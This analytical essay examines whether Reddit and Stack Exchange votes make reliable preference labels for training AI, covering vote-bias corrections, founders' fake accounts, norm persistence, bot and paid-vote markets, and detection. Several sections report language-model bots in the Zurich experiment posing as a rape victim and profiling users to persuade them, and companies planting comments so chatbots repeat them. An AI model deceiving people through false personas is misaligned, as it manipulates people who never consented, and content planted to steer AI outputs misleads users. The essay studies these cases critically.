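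Suppose λ and β are both 1, and an answer of average length has a quality of 0. If it is ranked first and all its votes so far are upvotes, x is 1 + 1/2 = 1.5, so the next vote has an 82% chance of being an upvote. If the same answer is ranked ninth with evenly split votes, x is 0.5 + 1/10 = 0.6, and the chance falls to 65%. Once CVA has estimated these effects, it calculates how people would vote on each answer across the whole range of ranks and vote histories and averages the results, so that every answer is judged under the same conditions.

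Liu and colleagues demonstrate this with two answers that each receive three upvotes, one always in first place and the other always in second. Both have the same net votes, but CVA gives the one in second place a slightly higher quality, 0.486 against 0.466. In another example, one answer gets three upvotes followed by three downvotes, while the other gets alternating upvotes and downvotes. Both have a net score of zero, but CVA rates the first lower because its later downvotes went against a favourable majority.

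They then applied CVA to the 120 largest Stack Exchange communities. They used data up to October 2022 and included only questions with at least five answers. No one knows the true quality of these answers, so they had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate how helpful each one was. They used Kendall's tau to measure agreement with these ratings. Tau is the share of answer pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order. The table gives the results for the eight communities they report in detail.

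| Community | Net votes | CVA |
|---|---|---|
| React (programming) | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Ask Ubuntu | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| MathOverflow | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Theoretical computer science | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Politics | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Philosophy | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Mathematics (site policy) | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Code golf (site policy) | 0.18 | 0.16 |

Ignoring ties, the share of pairs in the same order as GPT-4o's ratings rose from 54% to 63% for politics. The gain for philosophy was only about one percentage point, and the result for code golf got slightly worse. CVA matched the ratings better than net votes did in 81% of the 120 communities, and better than the Chinese Voting Process, an earlier method that corrects for herding but not position, in 92%.

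So CVA usually helps, but even the corrected order is only modestly related to the ratings. Some of the disagreement may come from flaws in GPT-4o's ratings. It saw up to four readers' comments with each answer, and those readers could see the score when they wrote them. Liu and colleagues also measured quality by how positive the comments were, which has the same problem, and got similar results. In a test where the true quality was known, CVA recovered it better than net votes did in all eight communities. But they had generated the votes in that test with CVA's own formula, which gave it an advantage.

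CVA also leaves out people who read an answer and didn't vote, so it can show whether the votes an answer received were unusually positive, but not whether most readers were indifferent. If 20 of 1,000 readers upvote one answer, 200 of 1,000 upvote another, and nobody downvotes either, 100% of the votes on each are upvotes.

The method also assumes that, once quality is taken into account, only an answer's length can affect both its standing and how people vote on it. A well-known author could break this assumption by attracting early votes and making later readers more favourable. Liu and colleagues say the model could include reputation, which would help with the effect Dev and colleagues describe.

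A developer could try CVA on Stack Exchange data, which shows the order of the votes. Reddit is harder because its public interface doesn't show when people voted, as Tausczik and Cupani (2020) point out in *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit*. Stoddard got around this by checking the site every ten minutes, but Reddit changed its interface after he had collected most of his data, and he says the same collection would now break its limits on requests. SHP contains only final scores and posting times, which aren't enough to apply either correction.

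### Hiding scores and shuffling the order

A forum can also try to prevent the distortion. Since 2013, Reddit has let moderators hide each new comment's score for up to a day. Tausczik and Cupani found that 34 of 226 subreddits about software and data science (15%) used the setting, typically for an hour. On average, 48% of comments appeared within an hour of the post and 64% within five hours. Hiding scores for an hour may therefore cover much of the early competition in a busy thread, but many people could still vote after the scores appear.

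Hiding scores doesn't remove position bias, since Reddit still puts comments with more votes higher up. Readers can even work out roughly which comments are ahead by sorting them. Tausczik and Cupani didn't test whether hidden scores made the final totals more accurate. They studied how the setting might affect discussion by comparing the 34 subreddits with 34 similar ones that kept scores visible:

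| Measure | Scores visible | Scores hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that got a reply | 71% | 80% |
| Replies with links, per post | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Poor replies, per post | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Blocks of code in replies, per post | 0.24 | 0.14 |

One possible explanation is that visible scores discourage some people from joining in but reward those who put in more effort, such as by writing code. Moderators chose whether to hide scores, so other differences between the subreddits may have contributed. If this explanation is right, hiding scores changes which replies people write as well as how they vote, and a developer might get more accurate labels for a worse set of answers.

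To reduce position bias, Glenski and colleagues suggest partly randomising the order of posts, but this would show readers more bad material. In an experiment by Lerman and Hogg that Stoddard describes, ordering articles by popularity did the most to focus people's attention on the good ones. Ye and colleagues make a smaller change, shuffling only comments with equal votes. Most comments start with equal votes, so this could matter a good deal in the first minutes of a thread, but they tried it only on final totals.

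A forum could avoid most of this trade-off by showing, say, 2% of visitors the comments in random order without scores, and counting their votes separately. The other 98% would still see the best-liked comments first. The separate count would grow slowly, but GuessTheKarma suggests that a few independent votes can be as informative as hundreds of ordinary ones.

### A blind test for comments

The most direct way to check labels made from votes is to give the same pairs to people who can't see the votes. GuessTheKarma did this for images, which people can judge in seconds. *Too Good to Be Real* (2026) used a similar format for text, asking 100 students who regularly used discussion or question-and-answer sites to compare a real answer from a platform with a machine-written one. The students saw the two in random order, without knowing which was which, and chose the one they would rather like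 or endorse. Replacing the machine-written answer with a second human comment would turn this into a test of forum labels.

For SHP, researchers could draw 1,000 pairs with a wide range of score ratios and time gaps, and collect 20 judgments on each. GuessTheKarma collected about as many judgments in total, but spreading them over more pairs would reduce the margin of error from 4.6 percentage points to about 3. The raters would see the original post and both comments in random order, with no scores, dates or usernames. They should come from the subreddits concerned because, although experience with Reddit made no difference in GuessTheKarma, judging advice about engineering takes more knowledge than judging a picture. They would need to be paid, since comparing long comments is not much fun.

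The result would need a standard of comparison, since readers disagree even without outside influence. Researchers could split the raters into two groups and measure how often the groups' majorities agree. If the groups agree on 90% of pairs but the forum's labels match them on only 70%, something about forum voting, such as position, herding or an unusual set of voters, is causing a large share of the errors. If the groups agree on only 72%, most of the apparent errors are close calls. For matters of taste, Resnick and colleagues also recommend comparing labels with one rater at a time, because a majority verdict treats a 51% preference the same as a 90% one.

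Two more groups of raters would help identify the cause. One would see the real scores beside the comments, and the other would see the scores swapped. Everyone would read both comments, so any difference between these groups would come from herding rather than unequal attention. Researchers could include pairs that SHP's timing condition excludes, to see how many correct labels it discards. They could also check whether the wrongly labelled winners tend to be shorter, funnier or posted earlier than the comments people preferred when they couldn't see the votes.

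## Can a forum's first accounts shape what later members value?

A blind test would show what a forum's members prefer when they can't see the votes, but not how they came to prefer it. Reddit's founders wrote most of its earliest posts under invented names, partly to influence what kind of site it became. If later members learned their tastes from those posts, even independent votes would partly reflect what the two founders wanted in 2005. Experiments show that a few early choices can decide what a group later favours. On Reddit, the evidence suggests that each subreddit's norms matter more than how the site began.

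### What the founders did in 2005

Steve Huffman and Alexis Ohanian launched Reddit in the summer of 2005. In a video for Udacity, an online education company, Huffman recalled that there were "tons of … fake users" in the first couple of months, according to The Daily Dot's *How Reddit's cofounders built Reddit with an army of fake accounts*. He had built a submission form with fields for a link, a title and a username. The Mary Sue's *Reddit Was Built On Legions of Fake Accounts* explains that submitting the link registered that username as a new account. Business2Community adds that only the founders could see the username field.

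Neowin quotes Huffman's two reasons for the fake accounts, that they "set the tone" and "made the site feel alive". In Big Think's *Faking (Then Making) It*, Ohanian calls the practice "deception, frankly". He thought visitors would be disheartened to find that one or two people had submitted every link. He says he doesn't feel too bad about it because Reddit had no comments yet, so he was never replying to himself.

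The fake accounts could set an example of which links to post, and OpenAI used links to build its training dataset WebText. But nobody could comment yet, so the accounts couldn't set an example for the comments that SHP compares.

People who were there remember the arrival of real users differently:

- Graham (2024), in *The Reddits*, says a core of real users was returning regularly within a few weeks. He co-founded Y Combinator and was one of the first users himself.
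- Ohanian told Big Think that "about a month or so" in, the founders spent a whole day voting without submitting anything. In a 2012 question-and-answer session that Techli reported, he put the turning point at about a month and a half and said they hadn't needed to vote either.
- Chris Slowe, Reddit's first employee, told Cannon (2016), in *Employee #1*, that the founders' alternative accounts supplied most of the front page for about four months. He thinks it was November when Huffman took a few hours off and came back to find new posts. Huffman was delighted by one very active stranger, who turned out to be Slowe, his flatmate.

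These memories were recorded about five to nineteen years later. They may all be roughly right, since people can visit a site regularly for months before they post enough to fill its front page. The fake accounts probably dominated for between one and five months.

Reporters made stronger claims than the founders did. The Daily Dot and Business2Community say there were hundreds of fake accounts, but neither quotes a founder giving a figure. The Mary Sue says the real people who replaced the fake ones liked and submitted the same things. Mead, writing for Motherboard, says the founders' standards held as the site grew, and Neowin credits the founders with Reddit's whole quirky, rebellious spirit. None of them offers evidence of this influence beyond Huffman's remarks.

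Slowe and Graham give some support to the idea that a forum's first accounts can shape what later members value. Slowe says the snarky tone that still pervades Reddit comes from Huffman, and Graham says the site's curious, skeptical personality is Huffman's too. But they are talking about Huffman's general influence, not the fake accounts, and he had many other ways to shape the site because he built it.

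Huffman's account of Reddit's growth suggests that the original tone didn't last. In Sequoia Capital's *Reddit ft. Steve Huffman*, he recalls that politics displaced programming on the front page as the site grew, and that a fun place became an angry one. He created a subreddit for politics, then used "lots of my alts" to tell people who posted politics elsewhere to move it there. He would not have needed this second campaign if the first few months had fixed what users wanted.

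### Could the start still matter years later?

The founders' early links are too few to matter among the millions in WebText, so the early accounts could affect training data only through habits that members passed on to each other.

A group can keep a planted habit after the people who planted it have left. Jacobs and Campbell (1961) had small groups sit in the dark and say aloud how far a point of light moved. The light was still, but it appears to drift in the dark. Actors in the group gave exaggerated estimates, and the real participants went along with them. The researchers then replaced the members one at a time. The estimates stayed too high for several replacements after the last actor had left, but gradually returned to normal. Those participants could compare the group's estimates with what they saw. Forum members deciding what makes a good link may have less to compare their group's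 standard with, so a planted standard could last longer.

On Reddit, newcomers copy local habits quickly. Rajadesingan, Resnick and Budak (2020), in *Quick, Community-Specific Learning*, studied political subreddits with stable, distinctive rates of toxic comments. They compared newcomers' first comments in a subreddit with their comments elsewhere the month before, and with comments by people who hadn't joined.

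Suppose 5% of comments by people who don't join a subreddit are toxic. People about to join average 4.5% elsewhere, but only 2% of their first comments in the new subreddit are toxic. Self-selection then accounts for 0.5 percentage points of the difference, and learning the norm before posting accounts for 2.5 points. These numbers are invented, but in the real data, too, learning before posting did the most to keep norms stable, and self-selection played a smaller role. Newcomers nearly matched the local level from their first comment. A norm could therefore survive a complete change of membership, as each new member copies earlier members who did the same.

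Koshy, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Group Socialization in Online Communities*, found a similar pattern in the vocabulary of 112 subreddits created in 2018. In their model, each word of a comment comes either from the subreddit's own vocabulary or from that of other subreddits the writer used the month before. This model predicted new users' words slightly better than one where everybody fully adopts the local vocabulary, and both did much better than one where people only use their old vocabulary. So newcomers have some effect on a community, but less than it has on them. Koshy and colleagues also cite a study by Lin and colleagues, which found that the language of several subreddits didn't change significantly after Reddit added them to its default feed and they gained a huge number of users.

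Toxicity and vocabulary measure how people write, not what they upvote, and none of this work follows a norm for more than a decade. Most of the evidence also concerns individual subreddits, which weakens the case for an effect of the site's founding. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022) identified 35,840 subreddits with stable toxicity levels that differed clearly from the site's average. Because Huffman and Ohanian founded the whole site, their early posts can't explain why these subreddits differ from each other.

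The early posts might still explain the norms that the subreddits share, but people could have learned at least some of those norms almost anywhere. Eisenstein, Gilbert and their co-authors examined 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 leading subreddits. They found that some norms applied almost everywhere, some only in certain groups of subreddits, and others in just a few unusual ones. The nearly universal norms include rules against racism and personal attacks, as Rajadesingan and colleagues note.

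For a dataset like SHP, each subreddit's founders may matter more than Reddit's founders. *Tell me who its founders are* (2025) estimated the personalities of 35,164 founders of online communities from their writing, and found that communities with more conscientious and agreeable founders had more engaged members. *How founder motivations, goals, and actions influence early trajectories of online communities* (2024) cites research in which Facebook groups were more likely to survive if their founders posted actively and recruited people who weren't already friends. Both findings are about whether a community thrives, not what its members like. They are also correlations, and agreeable people may simply start groups on subjects that attract engaged members.

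*Averaging Gone Wrong* (2016) points out that enthusiasts are more likely to join a community early, so later members may behave differently even if no norm has changed. Owners can also change norms abruptly, as the owners of Digg, a rival of Reddit, did when they redesigned the site.

Reddit's history can't show whether later users imitated the fake accounts or already shared their taste, because the site launched only once. Ohanian says the first real users were mostly readers of Graham's essays who were interested in technology, much like the founders. They might have posted the same kinds of links on an empty site. Even if somebody identified every fake account and found that later users posted very similar links to theirs, either explanation could be right. To tell them apart, we would need several Reddits with similar visitors and different first posts.

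### Experiments with more than one history

In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) created such histories for political opinions, using the parallel-worlds design that Salganik and colleagues had used for songs. They recruited equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and randomly assigned them to ten worlds. The 2,271 participants in the main experiment said whether they agreed with 20 statements on unfamiliar issues, such as robot lawyers and banning cryptocurrencies. In eight of the worlds, but not the other two, participants could see whether the Democrats or the Republicans before them had been more likely to agree with each statement.

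Without this information, the shares of Democrats and Republicans who agreed with a statement typically differed by about 10 percentage points. With it, the gap was 21 points among people who identified weakly with their party and 29 among those who identified strongly. But chance often determined which party took which side. On 13 of the 20 issues, the party more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. In one world, most Democrats supported a statement about student character and Republicans opposed it, while in four others the parties' positions were reversed. Between any two of the eight worlds, the probability that the parties had swapped sides on an issue was 49%, close to the 50% expected if sides were assigned at random.

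Each world had roughly 230 people, so the first ten to respond to a statement were only about 4% of the total, but their answers predicted how the parties would divide among later respondents. Macy and colleagues compared these predictions with ones based on the answers of people who saw no party information. In a second version, 2,310 people had to explain why a party might hold each position and then predict which party would agree more, with a chance of winning $100.

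| Version | Correlation with the first ten answers | Correlation with uninfluenced answers |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion survey | 0.67 | 0.18 or 0.43 |
| Prediction game | 0.42 | 0.69 |

(The paper gives two different values for what seems to be the same correlation in the survey. The first ten answers were the better predictor either way.)

In the survey, the first ten answers accounted for about 45% of the variation in later party divisions (the square of the correlation), compared with only 18% in the game. Macy and colleagues expected the prize to make people follow the crowd more, but 38% of predictions went against the crowd, perhaps because the explanation task had made people think about the issue itself. A forum that gets members to give reasons may therefore depend less on its first members than one where people vote quickly.

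Unlike in van de Rijt's reanalysis of Music Lab, the worlds did not become more alike over time. Macy and colleagues attribute this to showing people only which party was ahead, not by how much, so a few dissenters changed nothing unless they reversed the lead. A post's score shows the size of a lead, as Music Lab's counts did. A forum's reputation is more like the party label, because newcomers can tell that a forum likes jokes without knowing how narrow the majority is. If so, early posts that establish what a forum likes could have a more lasting effect than early votes on any one post.

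The early participants in the previous experiment were real people whose answers happened to lean one way. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested deliberate influence by planting people in groups that already had a convention. The 194 participants were in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly paired group members each suggested a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people who always suggested the same alternative name.

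In the five groups where these people were less than 25% of the total, an average of only 6% of the others were using the new name by the end. In the five where they were 25% to 31%, most of the others adopted it, and at 31% everyone did. In one of the five comparisons, one extra person was enough to change the result from failure to success.

The threshold is well below half because people judge from small samples, in which most partners may have used the new name by chance. In Centola and colleagues' model, people remember roughly their last 12 partners and use whichever name more of them used. When 15% of partners use the new name, the chance that at least 7 of the last 12 used it is about 0.07%. At 25%, it is about 1.4%, or twenty times as high. Each person who switches makes the new name more common for everyone else, and above the threshold people switch to it faster than they switch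 back.

Centola and colleagues warn that the 25% threshold is not universal, and their participants, who lost money for being different, had more reason to conform than forum voters do. Reddit's founders also had an easier task, because an empty site has no convention to overturn. The experiment is more relevant to whether their norms could have lasted. If a determined quarter of a group can replace a settled convention, it can also replace a norm set by the founders. In a new subreddit with 20 active members, that might take five people, or one person with five accounts.

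### Is a copied preference still a person's own?

Suppose Reddit's founders taught a million people to enjoy skeptical posts about technology. Those people now sincerely like such posts, and their votes accurately reflect that. We learn most of our tastes from others, including in food and music, so it seems odd to dismiss this one as an artifact because some of the first accounts to display it were fake.

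Research on how people form preferences makes the charge harder still to defend. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), the psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs of bets like this one:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Of 173 participants, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. People seem to focus on the odds when they choose and on the prize when they set a price. Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, instead of reporting one they already have.

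If that is true of forum votes, people also construct their preferences when scores are hidden, so hiding the scores doesn't reveal a purer preference. A preference shaped by the forum is no more an artifact than any other. Independent judgment would still be a useful benchmark, because each judgment adds new information and nobody with a stake in the result has chosen what the voter sees.

Some economists doubt that preferences are so fluid. Grether and Plott suspected that people had answered carelessly, but found the same reversals in 1979 when real money was at stake. Plott later proposed that people have stable preferences but need practice and incentives to discover them. In line with this, Cox and Grether found in 1996 that the reversals largely disappeared after people repeated the task several times in certain auctions. On this view, an experienced cook voting on recipes has a settled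 preference that a visible score could distort, while a first-time visitor to the forum may not have one.

The philosopher Jon Elster gives a reason to care where a preference came from, even if it is stable. His book *Sour Grapes* (1983) discusses the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, one that adjusts to what is available without the person intending it, and argues that satisfying it is a poor measure of how well off someone is. He distinguishes it from learning, because a person who has tried two things and prefers one will usually still prefer it when both are available, while the fox might well want the grapes again if the branch were lower.

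Most forum members can read something else, so their tastes aren't adaptive in this strict sense. But a reader who only ever sees jokes at the top of the page may stop wanting long explanations. Elster's distinction suggests a test. A forum could give long explanations equal prominence for a month. If readers soon vote for them, the earlier votes were a poor guide to what readers would choose from a full range. If they still prefer jokes, that preference is more likely to be their own. The test wouldn't rule out conformity, which Elster treats as a separate threat to autonomy, so readers would also need to vote without seeing others' votes.

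Other philosophers think Elster puts too much weight on a preference's origin. Martha Nussbaum points out that adjusting our desires to our circumstances is often healthy, as when an adult gives up a childhood dream of becoming an opera star. She thinks it matters more whether what people have learned to accept is bad for them. Donald Bruckner, in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), argues that an adaptive preference can still give a person good reason to act if they would endorse it on reflection. To apply Bruckner's standard, we could tell Reddit users about the fake accounts and ask whether they still endorse their preferences. Most would probably say yes, and their preferences would then count as genuine despite how they began.

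Even a genuine preference may apply in only one forum. Rajadesingan and colleagues found that people who adjusted to a new subreddit's level of toxicity went on posting toxic comments in other political subreddits as often as before. They had learned how to behave in the new subreddit, but their tastes hadn't changed. If votes work the same way, a developer who uses them to train a general-purpose assistant is applying one forum's norms to people who don't share them, including the forum's own members when they are elsewhere.

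## How much forum activity now comes from bots and paid promotion?

Reddit's founders ran fake accounts for a few months in 2005 to make an empty site look busy. Companies now sell Reddit accounts, comments and votes to anyone who wants to promote something, and Reddit revokes nearly 2 million fake votes a day. Nobody has established how many it misses. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is consistent with planted material making up between a fraction of a percent and several percent of what stays on the site, and probably more in forums that influence what people buy.

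### What Reddit catches

Most of the current figures come from Reddit. In June 2026, Huffman, now its chief executive, wrote that the company revokes nearly 2 million inauthentic votes a day and blocks up to 23 million views of spam, according to PPC Land's *Reddit at 21* (2026). Reddit repeated both figures on its website in July. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* reports that the company also said its systems, which now include language models, catch roughly 25,000 spam posts and comments a day.

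Reports of the July announcement disagree about what some of the numbers mean. Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*, treats that figure as a sign that spam has grown. But Open Magazine's *Algorithm against Algorithm* quotes Reddit as saying that it blocks these views "before they ever reach a human user". Because these views never happened, Reddit must have estimated the number. Hutchinson also describes a 20% fall in users' exposure to spam as year-over-year, while Engadget says Reddit compared January to March 2026 with the previous three months.

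Reddit's users wrote over 2.2 billion posts and comments in the second half of 2025, or about 12 million a day, according to TorrentFreak's *Reddit Reports Resurgence in User Bans over Copyright Infringement*, which draws on the company's transparency report. The 25,000 that Reddit catches each day are about 0.2% of that. Reddit calls them "net new", which probably means that its older systems would have missed them, so it should catch more spam than that in total. Moderators and staff removed more than 150 million posts and comments in those six months, or about 7%, for many different reasons.

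The reports don't include the total number of votes. The two million fake votes revoked each day equal about one for every six new posts and comments, but someone promoting a post usually wants several votes on it. If each promoted post or comment got 20 fake votes, the two million would be spread over 100,000 posts and comments, or 0.8% of a day's total.

### What a removal count leaves out

The number of fake votes that Reddit revokes depends on two things:

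fake votes revoked = fake votes cast × share detected

If Reddit detects 90% of fake votes, it misses about 220,000 a day. If it detects 50%, it misses 2 million, and if it detects 10%, it misses 18 million. A higher count next year could mean that fake voting had grown or that Reddit had got better at finding it. The fall in exposure to spam is also ambiguous, because Reddit can measure exposure only to spam that it eventually recognises.

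Estimating the share of fake accounts that Reddit detects requires identifying a set of them by other means and checking how many Reddit had already removed. The closest example is from 2018, when Reddit banned 944 accounts linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran covert political campaigns online. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) reports that 282 of these accounts had earned karma. Routine moderation had removed 145 of those 282, or 51%, before Reddit began its investigation.

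Even 51% is probably too favourable, since it leaves out accounts that neither the moderators nor the investigators found. The figure also predates language models that could write convincing comments. Novaknown found no reports of Reddit removing a political influence operation between 2024 and 2026. There may have been few operations to find, or Reddit may have missed them or removed them without announcing it.

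Real readers may follow a fake vote before Reddit revokes it, so the harm depends on how long the vote counts. The reported figures don't include that duration. A fake vote probably does nothing if it is revoked within seconds, but after a day it may already have decided which comment tops the thread.

### Proving that an account is human

Huffman announced new rules on bots in March 2026. PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) explains that Reddit labels permitted bots "App" once their developers register them, and removes harmful ones. It removes an average of 100,000 bot accounts a day, a rate that predates the new rules.

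If an account looks automated, for example because it posts too fast, Reddit may ask for proof that a person runs it. The company says these checks "will be rare and will not apply to most users", according to Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*.

The simplest check is a passkey, a login method that requires a physical action, such as touching a sensor. This suggests that a person is present, but not that each account belongs to a different person. Someone with fifty accounts could approve them all, and those votes would distort a score as much as fifty from a bot. Reddit is also considering World ID, a biometric service meant to confirm that each user is a separate individual. That would do more to stop fake votes, but only among the accounts Reddit decides to check.

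Reddit's sitewide rules don't cover AI-written text that a person posts, so a marketer who pastes in a chatbot's praise for a product would pass the human check. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* quotes Huffman as calling AI writing "part of how people will communicate in the future (albeit annoying)". Individual subreddits can still forbid it.

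In October 2026, Huffman also announced that Reddit would become a "primarily logged-in experience" (McKay, 2026, *Reddit Will Force Users to Log In Soon*). An account doesn't prove that someone is human, so this should do little to reduce fake activity. But the change could give Reddit better records of who saw each comment, which it would need to correct votes for unequal visibility.

### What sellers charge

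Sellers advertise fake votes at very low prices. Novaknown collected most of the prices below in November 2026. The REDCmts price comes from *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?* by Vijeh, who runs a website for knife collectors and looked into paid promotion in the forums he reads.

| Offer | Seller | Advertised price |
|---|---|---|
| One upvote | UpvoteMax | $0.02 |
| One downvote | UpvoteMax | $0.01 |
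| One comment from an aged account | UpvoteMax | $0.20 |
| One comment from an aged account | REDCmts | $9.99 |
| A new account | AccsMarket | $0.093 |
| An account registered in 2022 | AccsMarket | $0.555 |

At these prices, the 67 planted votes that would have created a false label in the raspberry example would cost $1.34. But these are sellers' claims, and we can't tell from a price list whether the votes arrive or how many get past Reddit's checks. REDCmts charges fifty times as much as UpvoteMax for what sounds like the same comment, so some buyers are probably not getting what they expect. Novaknown estimates that about 40 cents will lift a post into the score range of posts that chatbots quote, but that also depends on Reddit counting all 20 votes.

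The sellers' descriptions are still a useful guide to what they think Reddit looks for. UpvoteMax says its accounts are at least six months old and that it delivers 50 votes an hour so the rise looks natural. It recommends using its downvotes against "a competing post", the tactic Glenski and Weninger call reverse vote nudging.

### Peptide sellers on a biohacking forum

Marketers have a newer reason to plant comments on Reddit, because chatbots cite it more often than most sources and can carry a planted comment to people who never open the site. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) describes brands posting disguised advertisements there so that ChatGPT and Gemini will mention their names.

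In May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and companies sell some of them for unapproved uses or on the grey market. The moderators said that companies selling peptides and hormone replacement therapy had been secretly promoting themselves in the subreddit to influence chatbots' answers (Koebler, 2026, *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*).

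Moderators read far more of a forum's suspicious posts than ordinary members do, so their judgment deserves some weight. But they also blamed a sharp rise in interest in peptides and a large amount of AI-written material, and some of those posts presumably came from sincere people. Banning the whole subject suggests they couldn't reliably separate the advertisements from the rest. The ban also applies only to new posts, so a developer who collected the subreddit's older peptide discussions could still get planted posts along with genuine ones.

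### Who recommends knives?

Vijeh tried to measure paid promotion instead of relying on moderators' impressions. He collected 51,129 comments from six subreddits about knives and used a small language model to find the brands they mentioned. He expected a paid campaign to show up as a few accounts repeatedly naming the same brand, especially in threads where someone asks what to buy.

He scored each of the 987 accounts with at least ten comments on how often it named brands, with extra weight for repeating the same brand, and then looked at the top 5%, or 49 accounts. If these accounts were just talkative, they should have appeared in buying threads about as often as expected from their total number of brand mentions. To estimate that expected rate, he left every brand mention in place and shuffled the authors' names among the mentions 1,000 times.

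The 49 accounts wrote 11.3% of the 1,471 brand mentions in buying threads, compared with 7.9% expected by chance. The excess is about 50 mentions, or 3.4% of the total. For one brand, the accounts wrote 31% of the mentions, against an expected 8%. Vijeh singled out this brand because its figure was extreme, so a new sample would probably show a smaller share.

An earlier version of the test, with 21,673 comments, found nothing. Testing again after a negative result makes a false alarm more likely, but Vijeh had a good reason. He had been saving threads soon after they appeared, before most of the recommendations arrived, and the first version included only about 800 mentions.

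The concentration doesn't prove that the accounts were paid. Someone who loves a brand, an employee posting in their spare time, or a regular from the brand's own subreddit will also name it repeatedly and seek out people who are choosing a knife. Vijeh also checked the accounts' full Reddit histories, which were 4.5 years old and covered 66 subreddits, the same as for a comparison group. These histories fit unpaid posting better than newly created accounts would, but they don't rule out payment, because sellers advertise old accounts with varied histories.

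The test could also miss paid promotion entirely. If a company spread its comments over hundreds of accounts, with one or two each, they would not be concentrated in a few accounts, and the analysis excludes accounts with fewer than ten comments. The 3.4% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on paid mentions. Better evidence would have to come from outside the comments, such as a seller's client list or login records showing that one person controls several accounts.

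### The Zurich experiment

In one case, we know which comments came from bots because the University of Zurich researchers who ran them admitted it. They had language models argue with members of r/changemyview, where people post an opinion and give a "delta" to anyone who persuades them to reconsider it. Novaknown reports that the bots wrote 1,783 comments in roughly four months and earned 137 deltas.

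Some of the replies were generic. For others, a second language model used the recipient's posting history to guess their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, so that the bot could tailor its argument. The bots also claimed false identities, including those of a rape victim and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

The reported success rate was 18% for tailored replies and 17% for generic ones, compared with about 3% for people. Tailoring seems to have made little difference. These rates don't match the totals, since 137 deltas for 1,783 comments is only 7.7%. The researchers must have left out some comments or counted differently. Unless we know whether they treated people's comments the same way, the comparison with people is hard to interpret.

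Another objection, from Willison (2025), is that the bots could invent personal stories, while honest people have to stick to what has happened to them. The experiment may show that lying helps anyone in a debate, not that language models argue better than people. This matters less for planted text, because a marketer's bot could lie too.

The researchers told the moderators only after they had finished collecting data, and the moderators told the subreddit's 3.8 million users in April 2025. Reddit called the study an "improper and highly unethical experiment", according to Ho (2025). Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said it was morally and legally wrong, and the company sent the researchers formal legal demands. The researchers dropped the study after the backlash. Secrecy had made the experiment more realistic, since people would have read the replies differently if they had known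 about the bots. But none of the people who argued with the bots had agreed to take part, and some may have confided in a bot posing as a victim.

The people arguing with the bots reportedly didn't notice anything unusual, and enough of the accounts stayed active for the experiment to run for months. Novaknown points out that these accounts would have passed Reddit's current human check, because each had a researcher behind it. The experiment didn't measure upvotes, so it doesn't show whether the bots' comments would have been preferred over others in a training dataset.

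None of the 1,783 Zurich comments can be in SHP, because the dataset's 41,646 pairs from r/changemyview all date from before 2023. A developer who collected new pairs from the same subreddit would have to trust that Reddit and the moderators had removed the Zurich comments, and would have no list of bots whose owners never disclosed them.

### How well can anyone spot a fake?

Software that recognises AI-written text would solve only part of this problem. A person can write a paid comment, and an honest user can have a chatbot improve their grammar. The software also makes mistakes, which matter a great deal when most comments are human. If we know how often it makes them, we can estimate the true share of AI-written comments:

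true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The detection rate is the share of AI-written comments that the software flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of human comments it flags. Suppose the software flags 6% of a forum's comments. The table shows how much the estimated share of AI-written comments depends on these two rates. All the numbers are invented.

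| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True share of AI-written comments |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 5% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 2% | 8.3% |

A forum can't easily know which row applies to it, because the software's accuracy on test examples may not hold for short comments, text from newer models, or text edited to sound more human. Even in the first row, about a third of the flagged comments are from people, so a moderator who deleted every flagged comment would drive away many sincere members. A developer cleaning a training dataset can be less careful, since losing 2% of the human comments does little harm unless they share a distinctive style.

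An account's behaviour may reveal more than its writing. Reddit says it looks for suspicious signals when someone creates an account, then uses language models to find coordinated patterns in what accounts post. Outsiders have less information. Moderators often check an account's posting history, but since 2025 Reddit has let users hide theirs, and moderators complained that bot farms were taking advantage of this. Hidden histories are still visible to Reddit's automated systems but not to researchers like Vijeh, who also don't know who cast each vote.

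### What range does the evidence allow?

Reddit's figures give a rough estimate of how much planted material remains. Suppose Reddit misses one spam post or comment for each one it catches, as the 51% from 2018 would suggest. If it caught only the 25,000 a day that it reports, another 25,000 would stay up each day, about 0.2% of new posts and comments. At the other extreme, if all 150 million removals in the second half of 2025 had been for spam, another 150 million would have stayed up, about 7% of the posts and comments that remained.

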